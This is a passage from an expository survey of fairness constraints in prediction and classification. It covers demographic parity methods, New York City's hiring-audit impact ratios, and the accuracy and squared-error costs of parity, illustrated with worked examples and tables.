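| COMPAS, race | 17.24 | 8.70 | 1.79 | 64.98% | 65.62% |
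| ACS-I, gender | 10.26 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 81.32% | 81.86% |
| ACS-I, race | 10.06 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 81.25% | 80.78% |

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty left a smaller parity gap in four of the six settings, but its advantage is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on COMPAS. In the four settings that don't use COMPAS, an older penalty on the mutual information between predictions and group had the smallest gap. The paper also leaves unclear whether the parity gap is calculated from decisions after a cut-off or from average predicted probabilities. If it is calculated from average probabilities, the mean-gap penalty minimises it directly, which would favour that penalty.

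The mean-gap penalty more than doubled the difference in hit rates between men and women on both Adult and ACS-I, while the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced it by 73% and 58%. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty also reduced the difference more than the mean-gap penalty did in each of the other four settings. Neither penalty uses recorded outcomes to compare the groups, so this improvement isn't guaranteed, but matching the full distributions evidently left the groups' hit rates closer here than matching the averages did.

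Liu and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, proving that for normal distributions it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They treat this as a sign of tighter control over unfairness, but that doesn't follow, because halving any penalty makes it smaller without making it stricter.

### Parity only where it matters

Other researchers have the opposite complaint, that matching whole distributions is too strict because it can require large changes to scores that affect no decision. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, propose requiring parity only at a few chosen points of the distribution. They note that EU and UK rules on pay reporting focus on medians and quartiles, and that audits of US lenders commonly focus on approval rates.

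In the main version of the method, a policymaker picks some score thresholds z and, for each one, the share ℓ of every group that should score at or below it. Choosing shares of 25, 50 and 75% gives all groups the same quartiles. In another version, the policymaker picks only the thresholds, and the method finds the shares that reduce accuracy the least.

The method adjusts finished scores. For a person in group g with score s, it chooses the new score y, from a fixed grid of values, that minimises

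p_g · (y − s)² + the sum of the charges λ for every threshold at or above y.

Here p_g is the group's share of the population, and the charges, which can be negative, differ between groups. A score just on the wrong side of a threshold moves across it, because this reduces the charge by more than the squared change in score, while scores far from the threshold stay the same.

If the narrow and wide groups from before have equal numbers of people and share one threshold at 0.7, the solution with the smallest average squared change selects 9.1% of each group. It raises narrow-group scores between about 0.63 and 0.70 to just above the threshold, and lowers wide-group scores between 0.70 and 0.77 to the threshold. This changes the scores of about 7% of each group. The average squared change is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for making the two distributions identical.

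But this adjustment also moves the group means, which were equal, about 0.005 apart. Neither mean parity nor parity at a cut-off therefore implies the other. The adjustment also reverses the order of some people near the threshold, so a member of the narrow group with a score of 0.64 now passes while a member of the wide group with a score of 0.76 does not.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on crime rates in 1,994 US communities. Matching three quartiles reduced the differences between groups around those points and distorted the predictions less than full matching did. Adding more thresholds brought the groups' whole distributions closer together but increased the error. This trade-off is expected because the best solution under a looser requirement is always at least as accurate as the best solution under a stricter one. In the simulations, they also measured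 error as the distance from the unconstrained model's scores, so that model had zero error by definition.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require scores above a threshold to have the same distribution in every group, but let the groups differ below it. Their examples are a hospital that monitors high-risk patients closely and an authority that gives subsidised housing to the highest-ranked applicants.

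When the share of people above the threshold is fixed, the best solution sets scores by rank within each group. People in the top share of their group get the average of all groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size, or a score just above the threshold if that average is too low. Everyone else keeps their own score, capped at the threshold. In the worked example, someone at the 97.7th percentile scores 0.7 in the narrow group and 0.9 in the wide group. If the rule covers the top 9.1% of each group, both get 0.8. Unlike parity at a single cut-off, this also gives the groups equal chances at higher cut-offs, which matters if the hospital or housing authority later becomes more selective.

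In a simulation, the adjustment had the side effect of leaving one group with no scores in a range just below the threshold and the other with a cluster just above it. Small errors in the scores could therefore decide many cases.

The tests on real data covered law students' grades, the same crime data and Californian house prices, with 20 repetitions each. As the threshold fell and parity covered more of the distribution, squared error rose and the maximum gap between the cumulative distributions shrank. The results ranged from those of the unconstrained model to those of full parity.

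Both methods need each person's group at prediction time and depend on choosing the right place to enforce parity. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere or give only a superficial appearance of compliance.

### New York City's hiring rule

New York City had to make this choice when it wrote rules for hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define what auditors should calculate.

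For tools that score candidates, DCWP's first draft, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), defined a group's "impact ratio" as its average score divided by that of the highest-scoring group. In the draft's example, the highest group average was 86 and Hispanic women averaged 47, for a ratio of 0.55.

The final rule uses the median instead. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample, and the impact ratio compares these shares. In the new example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 0.82. The rule took effect on July 5, 2023.

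DCWP says little about why it made the change. It writes that issues raised in public comments led to a second draft in December 2022, and lists "revising the required calculation" among the changes, but it doesn't describe what was wrong with averages.

One good reason to use the share above the median would have been that a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If the software added 100 points to everybody's score, the ratio would rise from 0.55 (47 to 86) to 0.79 (147 to 186), but the share above the median would stay the same. The median also limits the influence of a few extreme scores.

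Yet the share above the median still compares groups at only one point, where an employer selects half of all candidates. In the example with narrow and wide groups, both of New York's measures give a ratio of 1, while a cut-off of 0.7 gives a ratio of 0.14. The company Holistic AI raised a related problem in the second round of comments, in January 2023. On the page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, it warned that the measure "can be fooled by bimodal distributions", which have two separate peaks. DCWP made several changes after that round but kept the median.

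In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), from the same company, compared a group whose scores cluster around 50 with one whose scores cluster around 20 and 80. The means and medians are equal, so both measures equal 1, but a high cut-off selects only people from the second group and a low one rejects only people from that group. They suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible selection rates, or reporting the share of selection rates at which it is at least 0.8. The 0.8 threshold comes from the 80% rule, since Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

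They also examined 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models. The company's actual cut-off was 50. Checking each model for gender and ethnicity gave 20 cases. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the actual cut-off fell on different sides of 0.8, and in three of those four the median measure missed a disparity that the actual cut-off produced. The ratio of average scores understated the disparity in all four.

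So the final rule's measure gave the right result for the 0.8 limit in 16 of the 20 cases, even though the company didn't select at the median. The measure's weakness mainly affects tools that pass scores to a recruiter, because when a tool itself decides who moves forward, the rule requires auditors to compare the actual selection rates.

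## The cost in squared error

When a model may use group membership, the minimum increase in squared error from requiring mean parity depends only on the groups' sizes and average outcomes. The proof of this result also shows how each group's scores have to change.

### The minimum cost of equal averages

Let f* be the best unconstrained predictor and f any other predictor. Among people with the same inputs, the errors of f* average zero, so the squared error of f splits into two parts:

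E(Y − f)² = E(Y − f*)² + E(f − f*)².

The excess risk of f is therefore its average squared distance from f*.

If group membership is an input, the average of f* in each group k equals the group's average outcome, ȳₖ. Suppose f has the same mean, c, in every group. Its scores in group k then differ from those of f* by c − ȳₖ on average. The average of squared differences is never less than the square of the average difference, so group k's excess risk is at least (c − ȳₖ)². It equals that minimum only if every score in the group moves by the same amount. Over all groups, the excess risk is at least Σ pₖ(c − ȳₖ)², which is smallest when c is the overall average outcome ȳ. The minimum cost is therefore

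V = Σ pₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)²,

the between-group variance of average outcomes. To achieve it, one takes f* and shifts each group's scores by a constant.

For the Australian PISA data, with group shares of 25, 50 and 25%, V is about 0.0037. The shifts are the same as the errors in the earlier shared-average example: 7.8 points up for poor students, 0.7 up for the middle group and 9.2 down for wealthy students. Wealthy students account for about 58% of V and poor students for nearly all the rest.

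The variance of the outcomes is 0.247, which is the squared error of predicting 55.16% for every answer. Mean parity adds squared error equal to 1.5% of that variance. The increase is larger relative to the variance a model can explain. If the best predictor explained a quarter of the variance, mean parity would cancel about 6% of its improvement over a constant score.

V doesn't depend on how informative the inputs are. Better inputs reduce the squared error of the unconstrained and constrained predictors by the same amount, so the difference between their errors stays at V.

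Parity may appear to add less error when a model's group averages are wrong to begin with. NCD overestimated all three groups by about four points, which added about 0.0016 to its squared error. Setting its three group means to 55.2% would raise its error by 0.0021 rather than 0.0037. Nearly all of this difference comes from correcting the general overestimate, which NCD's users could do without closing the gap between groups.

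The constant shifts can also produce impossible probabilities. A wealthy student whose score from the best predictor is 5% would get −4%, and a poor student with 95% would get 103%. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 changes the group means again, so other scores have to move further. If the best predictor has scores this close to 0 or 1, equalizing the group means while keeping every score valid adds more than V to the squared error.

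Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, avoids this problem. It penalises a score by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, derive the best constrained scores for this loss. For two groups, their equation amounts to

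new score = old score − c · new score · (1 − new score),

where c is a positive constant for the group with the higher mean and a negative one for the other group. Scores near 0 or 1 hardly move. With c = 0.4, a score of 0.50 falls to 0.40, but 0.95 falls only to 0.92 and 0.05 only to 0.036.

### Why the first reductions are cheap

A penalty on the size-weighted variance of the group means usually closes only part of the gap. As the earlier comparison of variance and standard deviation showed, the best response to a penalty weight λ is to shrink each group's distance from the overall mean to 1/(1 + λ) of its original size. This gives

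remaining disparity D = V / (1 + λ)²,

cost C = V · (λ / (1 + λ))².

The square roots add up to a constant:

√C + √D = √V.

By the triangle inequality, no predictor can have a smaller sum, so this curve is the fairness-accuracy frontier for the variance of group means. The PISA groups would have these results:

| λ | Gap between wealthy and poor | Remaining variance of means | Cost, share of V | Cost in squared error |
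|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 points | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 13.6 points | 64% | 4% | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 8.5 points | 25% | 25% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 6% | 56% | 0.0021 |
| 9 | 1.7 points | 1% | 81% | 0.0030 |
| No limit | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.0037 |

The first reductions in the gaps add little squared error because f* minimizes squared error, and the error curve is flat at its minimum. Closing a fraction t of every gap adds t²V to the squared error, so the first tenth adds 1% of V and the last tenth adds 19%. At any point on the frontier, λ is the rate at which squared error increases per unit of variance removed.

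The squared error added by partly reducing a disparity also depends on how the disparity is measured. Halving the variance of the group means adds only 8.6% of V, but leaves a gap of 12 points between wealthy and poor students. Halving the gap itself adds 25% of V.

### The cost of equal distributions

Statistical parity requires more than shifts, because the groups' score distributions may also differ in spread or shape. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently found the best predictor for models that may use group membership. It works as follows:

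1. Calculate the person's best unconstrained score.
2. Find the person's rank within their own group, for example the 70th percentile.
3. Look up the score at that rank in every group.
4. Average these scores, weighted by group size.

In symbols, with Fₖ for the share of group k at or below a given score and Qⱼ(u) for the score at rank u in group j,

fair score = Σⱼ pⱼ · Qⱼ(Fₖ(f*)).

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. Suppose a quarter of candidates belong to group A and the rest to group B. At the 70th percentile, the market pays $40,000 in group A and $52,000 in group B. The fair salary for both is 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 52,000 = $49,000.

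Chzhen and colleagues calculate how much more an employer might have to pay under the rule. The combined salary of one candidate from each group rises from $92,000 to $98,000. But there are three candidates from group B for every one from group A, and the combined salary of three from B and one from A is $196,000 both before and after. The rule therefore leaves the average salary unchanged if the employer hires from the two groups in that proportion.

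This predictor is the best one for two reasons. First, for any common distribution, a group's scores move the smallest squared distance if everyone stays in order, so the person ranked 70th gets the 70th score. Second, the common score at each rank is the weighted mean of the groups' scores at that rank, which is the value with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from them. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution a Wasserstein barycentre, because it has the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to the groups' distributions.

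The cost is the between-group variance of the scores at each rank, averaged over all ranks. For mean parity, the same variance is calculated only once, from the group averages. With two groups, statistical parity costs p₁p₀W², where W is the 2-Wasserstein distance between their scores. As shown earlier, W² is the squared mean gap plus the variance of the differences between people of equal rank. So the cost is

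p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀)² + p₁p₀ · (variance of the paired differences).

The first term is V, the cost of mean parity, and the second is the extra cost of matching the rest of the distributions.

If both groups have normally distributed scores, the person z standard deviations above the mean scores m₁ + σ₁z in one group and m₀ + σ₀z in the other. The difference is (m₁ − m₀) + (σ₁ − σ₀)z. Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared difference gives

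cost = p₁p₀ · [(m₁ − m₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)²].

For two groups of equal size:

| Means | Standard deviations | Cost of mean parity | Cost of statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

In the second row, equalising the averages already makes the distributions identical, so statistical parity adds no further squared error. For scores that aren't normally distributed, the formula gives a lower limit on the added error, because differences in shape can only increase it.

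Averaging across groups also keeps the fair score between 0 and 1, because it is an average of valid probabilities. Shifting a score by a constant can push it outside that range.

Le Gouic and colleagues' theorem covers any fairness rule that depends only on the groups' score distributions, including a cap on the variance of the group means. With a cap of ε, squared error rises by (√V − √ε)², the same frontier as before. The exact result assumes that scores vary continuously. People who share a score have no unique rank, so Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

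Their method needs recorded outcomes only to train the original model. Estimating the ranks requires only the inputs and group labels of additional people. They prove that, for any original model, the expected largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of additional people from the smaller group. This limit is 0.06 with 10,000 people but 0.30 with 400, so the guarantee is weak for small groups.

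### Partial parity and the choice of weights

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, worked out what lies between the unconstrained predictor and full statistical parity. They measure unfairness by the weighted squared Wasserstein distance from the groups' distributions to their barycentre. Write U for the unfairness of f*, which is also the cost of removing it completely. To cut unfairness to a fraction α of U, the best predictor is a simple blend:

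blended score = √α · f* + (1 − √α) · fair score.

Mixing the unconstrained scores with the fair ones so that a fraction α of the unfairness U remains increases squared error by (1 − √α)²U. The square roots of this increase and the remaining unfairness therefore add up to √U, just as they add up to √V for mean parity. An institution with both sets of scores can reach any point on this frontier by changing the proportions of the mix, without retraining. An equal mix leaves a quarter of the unfairness and increases squared error by U/4.

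Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise that halving unfairness adds only about 8.5% as much squared error as full parity does. As with the variance of means, the figure looks favourable partly because unfairness is measured as a squared distance. The blend that halves unfairness still leaves 71% of every difference between people who hold the same rank within their own groups.

Their framework also lets the user choose how much each group counts. Suppose a 10% minority has an average score of 40, the majority averages 50, and the distributions are otherwise the same:

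| Weights | Common average | Minority's shift | Majority's shift | Excess risk, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group size | 49 | +9 | −1 | 9 |
| Equal | 45 | +5 | −5 | 25 |
| Inverse to group size | 41 | +1 | −9 | 73 |

Weighting by size moves the minority's scores most of the way to the majority's and adds the least total squared error. Inverse weights add eight times as much and lower nearly everyone's score. Chzhen and Schreuder's own risk measure would not show this difference, because it also applies the chosen weights to the errors and puts the added error at 9 in both cases. The drawback of weighting by size is that it moves each minority member's score nine times as far as each majority member's.

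### Where the cost comes from in a linear model

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, extend the formula for normal scores to any number of groups. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs in each group, total unfairness is

variance of the group means + variance of the groups' standard deviations,

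with both variances weighted by group size. They call the two terms first-moment and second-moment disparity. For the best unconstrained predictor, the first term is the cost of mean parity, and the second is what statistical parity adds.

The first-moment term splits further. One part comes from the coefficient on group membership, another from differences in the groups' average inputs, and a third from the interaction of the two. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and a model adds 1.2 points to a wealthy student's score for being wealthy and, on average, 7.8 points because of other inputs. The mean gap is 9 points, and the first-moment disparity is 9²/4 = 20.25 squared points:

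| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Group membership | 1.2² / 4 = 0.36 |
| Other inputs | 7.8² / 4 = 15.21 |
| Interaction | 2 × 1.2 × 7.8 / 4 = 4.68 |

Setting the coefficient on group membership to zero would remove the first and third parts but leave 75% of the disparity. If group membership counted against the wealthy students instead, the interaction would be negative, and removing the coefficient would widen the gap.

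The second-moment term arises when the inputs vary or correlate differently from group to group. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points among poor students and 14 among wealthy ones, the term would add 4²/4 = 4 squared points. To remove both disparities, Tierny and colleagues convert each score to standard deviations from its group's mean, then apply a common mean and standard deviation. The result is still a linear formula within each group, so an auditor can see how every coefficient changed.

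The split into direct and indirect parts has a limitation with three or more groups. The model codes group membership as a single number with one coefficient, so moving from group 1 to group 2 must have the same direct effect as moving from group 2 to group 3.

### When the model may not use the group

All the increases in squared error given so far are for a model that can make different predictions for people who have the same inputs but belong to different groups. A group-blind model has to close the gap using only those inputs.

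For someone with inputs x, let P(1|x) be the probability of belonging to group 1 and P(0|x) the probability of belonging to group 0. Define

w(x) = P(1|x)/p₁ − P(0|x)/p₀.

This number is positive if the inputs are more typical of group 1 and negative if they are more typical of group 0. The mean gap of any group-blind model f is the average of f(x) · w(x), so mean parity requires that average to be zero. Nabi and colleagues give a general solution for constraints of this form. If Δ is the mean gap of the best group-blind predictor, the best one with equal means is

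fair score = best group-blind score − (Δ / E[w²]) · w(x),

and the cost is

Δ² / E[w²].

Hounzinhin and colleagues' adjustment in proportion to q − p has the same form, because w = (q − p) / [p(1 − p)]. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023) derives a similar closed-form solution for kernel regression, a flexible kind of non-linear model, and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) derives one for limits on particular causal effects of the sensitive attribute.

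To see how the cost depends on what the inputs reveal, let ρ² be the share of the variance in group membership that they explain. It is 1 if the inputs identify everyone's group and 0 if they say nothing about it. The cost becomes

p₁p₀Δ² / ρ².

When ρ² is 1, this is the increase in squared error for a model that uses group membership. When ρ² is 0.1, closing a gap of the same size raises squared error by ten times as much. The increase is larger when the inputs reveal group membership poorly, because a change aimed at one group then largely affects both groups' scores.

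The difference is large in the earlier example where books at home accounted for the whole 8-point gap between wealthy and poor students. There, 70% of wealthy and 30% of poor students had many books, and students with many books got 65% of answers right, against 45% for the others. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and books are the only input. A model that may also use wealth can close the gap by adding 4 points to poor students' scores and subtracting 4 from wealthy students', which raises the squared error by 0.0016. Within each group, it keeps the 20-point difference between students with many books and the others. A group-blind model can close the gap only by giving everyone the same score, 55%, which raises the squared error by 0.0100. Here ρ² is 0.16, so the increase is 6.25 times as large.

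With more inputs, a group-blind model can keep some of that ability. In the linear example with past answers and books, closing the 7.8-point gap raised the squared error by 52 squared points and halved the variance of the scores. If the two groups are equal in size, shifting the same scores by group would have closed the gap and raised the squared error by 15.2 squared points.

Parity can add little squared error even when the inputs reveal little about group membership, because the gap Δ tends to be small too. If the inputs carry no information about group membership, a group-blind model has no gap, so parity adds no error. In general, the added error equals the variance of the best group-blind scores multiplied by their squared correlation with w. It is therefore large when the inputs that predict the outcome also reveal the group, and small when they are different inputs.

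A fair group-blind predictor can have low excess risk relative to its unconstrained version and still be inaccurate, since that version may already have lost accuracy by ignoring the group. Total squared error is therefore a better basis for comparing it with predictors that use the group. The best group-blind predictor with equal means never has lower total error than the best equal-means predictor that is allowed to use the group, because the predictors allowed to use the group include all the group-blind ones.

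### Statistical parity without the group

Full statistical parity is harder to analyse for group-blind models. According to *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024), earlier work had only partly characterised the best predictor, and the efficient algorithms had incomplete theoretical support. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterise the best predictor for two groups. Under mild conditions, it depends only on a person's best group-blind score and a number proportional to w. There is no explicit formula like the averaged score at each rank, but the formula for models that use the group is a special case of their result.

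In effect, the predictor estimates each person's group from the other inputs. People whose inputs are equally typical of both groups keep their original scores, and everyone else's scores are adjusted. Divol and Gaucher warn that predictions can then depend on facts unrelated to the outcome, because those facts help to identify the group.

They also prove that such a model can't fully preserve the original ranking within each group, unless the original scores already satisfied parity. The proof assumes that any set of inputs could belong to a member of either group. If the model preserved every difference in rank, each new score would correspond to one original score, the same in both groups. Equal distributions of new scores would then require equal distributions of original scores. So some people must end up tied with, or below, members of their own group who originally scored lower. In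 the books example, everyone ties. The people who lose out can include highly qualified members of the group that parity is meant to help. The averaged score at each rank, which uses group membership, keeps everyone within a group in order.

### Other losses and limited data

Squared error isn't always the right loss. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, show that much of the theory holds for other losses when the model may use the group. Under fairly general conditions, the best predictor with statistical parity still converts each person's original score to a rank within their group, then converts ranks to new scores in the same way for everyone. Only the second conversion depends on the loss:

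- For squared error and cross-entropy, the new score is the average of the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size.
- For absolute error, it is the median of a mixture of the groups' outcome distributions at that rank, which generally has no explicit formula.

Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the second conversion from data. They train a model for each group, turn its scores into ranks, and fit one increasing curve from ranks to outcomes for all groups. Using crime data from 1,994 US communities, they predicted quantiles such as the median instead of the average. Their method had a lower prediction loss than an earlier one that changed the original predictions as little as possible in squared distance. This is expected, since the smallest squared change isn't generally the one that raises a different loss the least.

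They also simulated two groups of equal size whose outcomes differed by a constant 1 or 5, using Huber loss, which gives less weight to extreme errors than squared error does. The constrained model lost clearly more accuracy with the larger difference. Under squared error, the cost would be a quarter of the squared difference, which is 0.25 for a difference of 1 and 6.25 for a difference of 5. The random noise in the simulated outcomes had a variance of about 94, so even the larger cost would be under 7% of the error that no model could avoid.

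These formulas all describe the best possible predictors, but a real model also makes errors because it learns from limited data. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, examines how much harder it is to learn the best predictor with statistical parity than the best unconstrained one. The upper limit on the learning error has two parts, one from ordinary regression and one from estimating how to convert each group's scores. The first part usually dominates when the inputs are complex, as with images or text, because the conversion only turns one number into another. If the conversion curve has one degree of smoothness, the second part shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), where n is the amount of data, so a thousand times as much data makes it about a hundred times smaller.

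Training the best ordinary model and adjusting its scores afterwards can therefore learn as fast as any method designed for statistical parity. The guarantee assumes that the conversions are well behaved, for example that they never stretch or compress differences between scores by more than a fixed factor. It also requires solving an optimisation problem that Fukuchi acknowledges may be difficult in practice.

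More data reduces this learning error but not the increase in error from parity itself. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that reliably cuts unfairness to a fraction α of U has an excess risk of at least (1 − √α)²U, no matter how large the sample is.

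## The cost in classification accuracy

Unlike squared error, accuracy changes only when a score crosses the cut-off. The same penalty on the gap between groups' average scores can therefore barely reduce accuracy in one set of people and reduce it a lot in another.

### Scores near the cut-off

Suppose a college admits applicants whose predicted chance of passing is above 0.5, and the predictions are the best available. A decision is correct if it admits an applicant who would pass or rejects one who would fail. In both examples below, the average prediction is 0.62 for wealthy applicants and 0.46 for poor applicants. A strong penalty closes this gap by lowering every wealthy applicant's prediction by 0.08 and raising every poor applicant's by the same amount.

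In the first example, few scores lie near the cut-off:

| Group | Scores before | Scores after | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.47, 0.32, 0.22 | 3 | 2 |
| Poor | 0.90, 0.70, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.98, 0.78, 0.43, 0.28, 0.23 | 2 | 2 |

Every score moves, but only one decision changes. Expected accuracy falls from 76% to 75%.

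In the second example, most scores lie near the cut-off:

| Group | Scores before | Scores after | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 0.75, 0.65, 0.57, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.57, 0.49, 0.49, 0.48 | 5 | 2 |
| Poor | 0.55, 0.47, 0.45, 0.43, 0.40 | 0.63, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51, 0.48 | 1 | 4 |

Six of the ten decisions change, and expected accuracy falls from 59% to 52%. Squared error rises by 0.0064 in both examples.

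If someone's true chance of a positive outcome is η, reversing the most accurate decision about them lowers the chance of being right by |2η − 1|. The drop is 0.10 for an applicant with η = 0.55 and 0.80 for one with η = 0.90. Reversing decisions near the cut-off of 0.5 therefore lowers accuracy only slightly.

Small shifts in a group's scores therefore also reduce accuracy only slightly. Let h be the share of the group per unit of score near the cut-off. Shifting the group's scores by a small amount t reverses the decisions for a share h·t of its members. Each reversal lowers the chance of a correct decision by t on average, so accuracy falls by about h·t². Squared error rises by t². If the group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is 1 and a shift of 0.08 lowers accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. If the model is less accurate than the best predictor, some reversals may be corrections,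 and accuracy can even rise.

### The best cut-offs

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out which classifier loses the least accuracy for a given gap in selection rates. Let q be the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to group 1, and p that group's share of the population. If group 1 has the higher selection rate, the best classifier accepts a person when

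η > 1/2 + λ(q − p),

where a larger λ narrows the gap further. People whose inputs are typical of group 1 face a higher cut-off, whichever group they belong to. The squared-error adjustment of Hounzinhin and colleagues also depends on q − p.

If the classifier may use group membership, q is either 1 or 0, and the formula gives a cut-off of 1/2 + λ(1 − p) for group 1 and 1/2 − λp for group 0. The cut-off moves further for the smaller group, and for a 10% minority it moves nine times as far as for the majority. This is because changing one decision alters a small group's selection rate more than a large group's, which justifies a larger loss of accuracy per decision. The smaller group's cut-off also moves further in the version in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026).

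The earlier example with books at home, where students with many books got 65% of answers right and the others 45%, shows how much it helps to know the group. If the wealthy and poor groups are the same size, the most accurate rule predicts a right answer exactly when a student has many books. It is correct 60% of the time, but it predicts a right answer for 70% of wealthy students and only 30% of poor ones. To make these rates equal, a rule that can't use wealth must again treat all students alike, and the best such rule predicts a right answer for everyone and is correct 55% of the time. A rule that uses wealth can predict a right answer for every student with many books and for four in seven of the other poor students, chosen by lottery. This raises the rate for poor students to 70% as well, and the rule is correct 58% of the time.

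Under the best cut-offs, the accuracy lost is the sum of |2η − 1| over everyone whose decision changes, divided by the total number of people. Menon and Williamson interpret this loss as a measure of alignment. Parity lowers accuracy substantially when the inputs that predict a positive outcome also identify the higher-scoring group, and does not lower it at all if the most accurate classifier already selects both groups at the same rate.

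They illustrate alignment with a single input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is positive when x is above 0, and a person belongs to group 1 when x is above some number t. At t = 0, the outcome and the group coincide, and equalising selection rates lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. At t = 0.5, group 1 is a quarter of the population, and all its members have positive outcomes, compared with a third of group 0. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is then to reject two-thirds of group 1, which lowers accuracy by about 17 points.

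The result also suggests the simple method of training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining them in the formula. Changing λ requires no retraining. Menon and Williamson tested this method on a German credit dataset, with age above 25 as the sensitive attribute. They found it generally competitive with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and more accurate when they required the gap to be very small.

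Using one cut-off per group also preserves the ranking of members within each group, which other fair classifiers may not do. *Within-Group Fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) describes two women applying to a college. An ordinary model accepts the first and rejects the second, and a model trained for parity does the reverse. If a classifier may use group membership, such reversals reduce accuracy unnecessarily, because moving that group's cut-off could achieve the same selection rate with fewer errors. Kim and colleagues add a training term that discourages changing decisions in both directions within a group, and report that it reduces such changes without lowering accuracy or parity.

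### A lower bound on the errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if any classifier selects two groups at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

The proof is short. Let ȳ₁ and ȳ₀ be the base rates and r the common selection rate. Each error changes the count of positive decisions by one relative to the count of positive outcomes, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and r. Therefore

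error₁ + error₀ ≥ |ȳ₁ − r| + |r − ȳ₀| ≥ |ȳ₁ − ȳ₀|.

If a gap in selection rates remains, the errors must add up to at least the outcome gap minus that remaining gap.

For the wealthy and poor Australian students in the PISA data, the base rates are 64.34% and 47.36%, so under parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.17. The student models that Zhang and colleagues tested were right about 73% of the time. If both groups have an error rate near 27%, the error rates sum to about 0.54, roughly three times the minimum, so the bound doesn't show that parity would reduce these models' accuracy. The bound would guarantee a loss only if the two groups' error rates averaged less than 8.5%.

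The bound is weak here because it limits total error, including the error that comes from unpredictable outcomes. It isn't a limit on the error that parity adds. The following cases, each with two groups, show how different the two can be:

| Case | Bound on summed errors | Lowest sum without parity | Lowest sum with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 90% chance in one group and a 60% chance in the other | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
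| Everyone has a 60% chance in one group; in the other, 60% are certain positives and 40% certain negatives | 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Outcomes are fully predictable, with the PISA base rates of 64% and 47% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

In the first case, the best decision is to accept everyone, which already satisfies parity, so requiring parity adds no error even though the base rates differ by 30 points. In the second, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero, but parity adds 0.08 to the summed errors. In the third, the bound is exact because parity causes all the error.

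Zhao and Gordon's own experiment has the same limitation. They predicted high incomes on the Adult census data, where the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. An ordinary neural network's error rates for the two groups already summed to more than that, 0.275. Adversarial training, which makes it harder to infer gender from the network's internal representation, reduced the gap in selection rates from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the overall error rate only from 15.7% to 16.6%. Multiplying the adversarial weight by ten reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the error rate to 20.1%. Most of that increase probably came from the training method, since such a small change in the gap can hardly require so large an increase in error.

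The bound also adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If one group is 1% of the population, overall accuracy can stay high even when that group's error rate is very large.

### The exact minimum, and several groups

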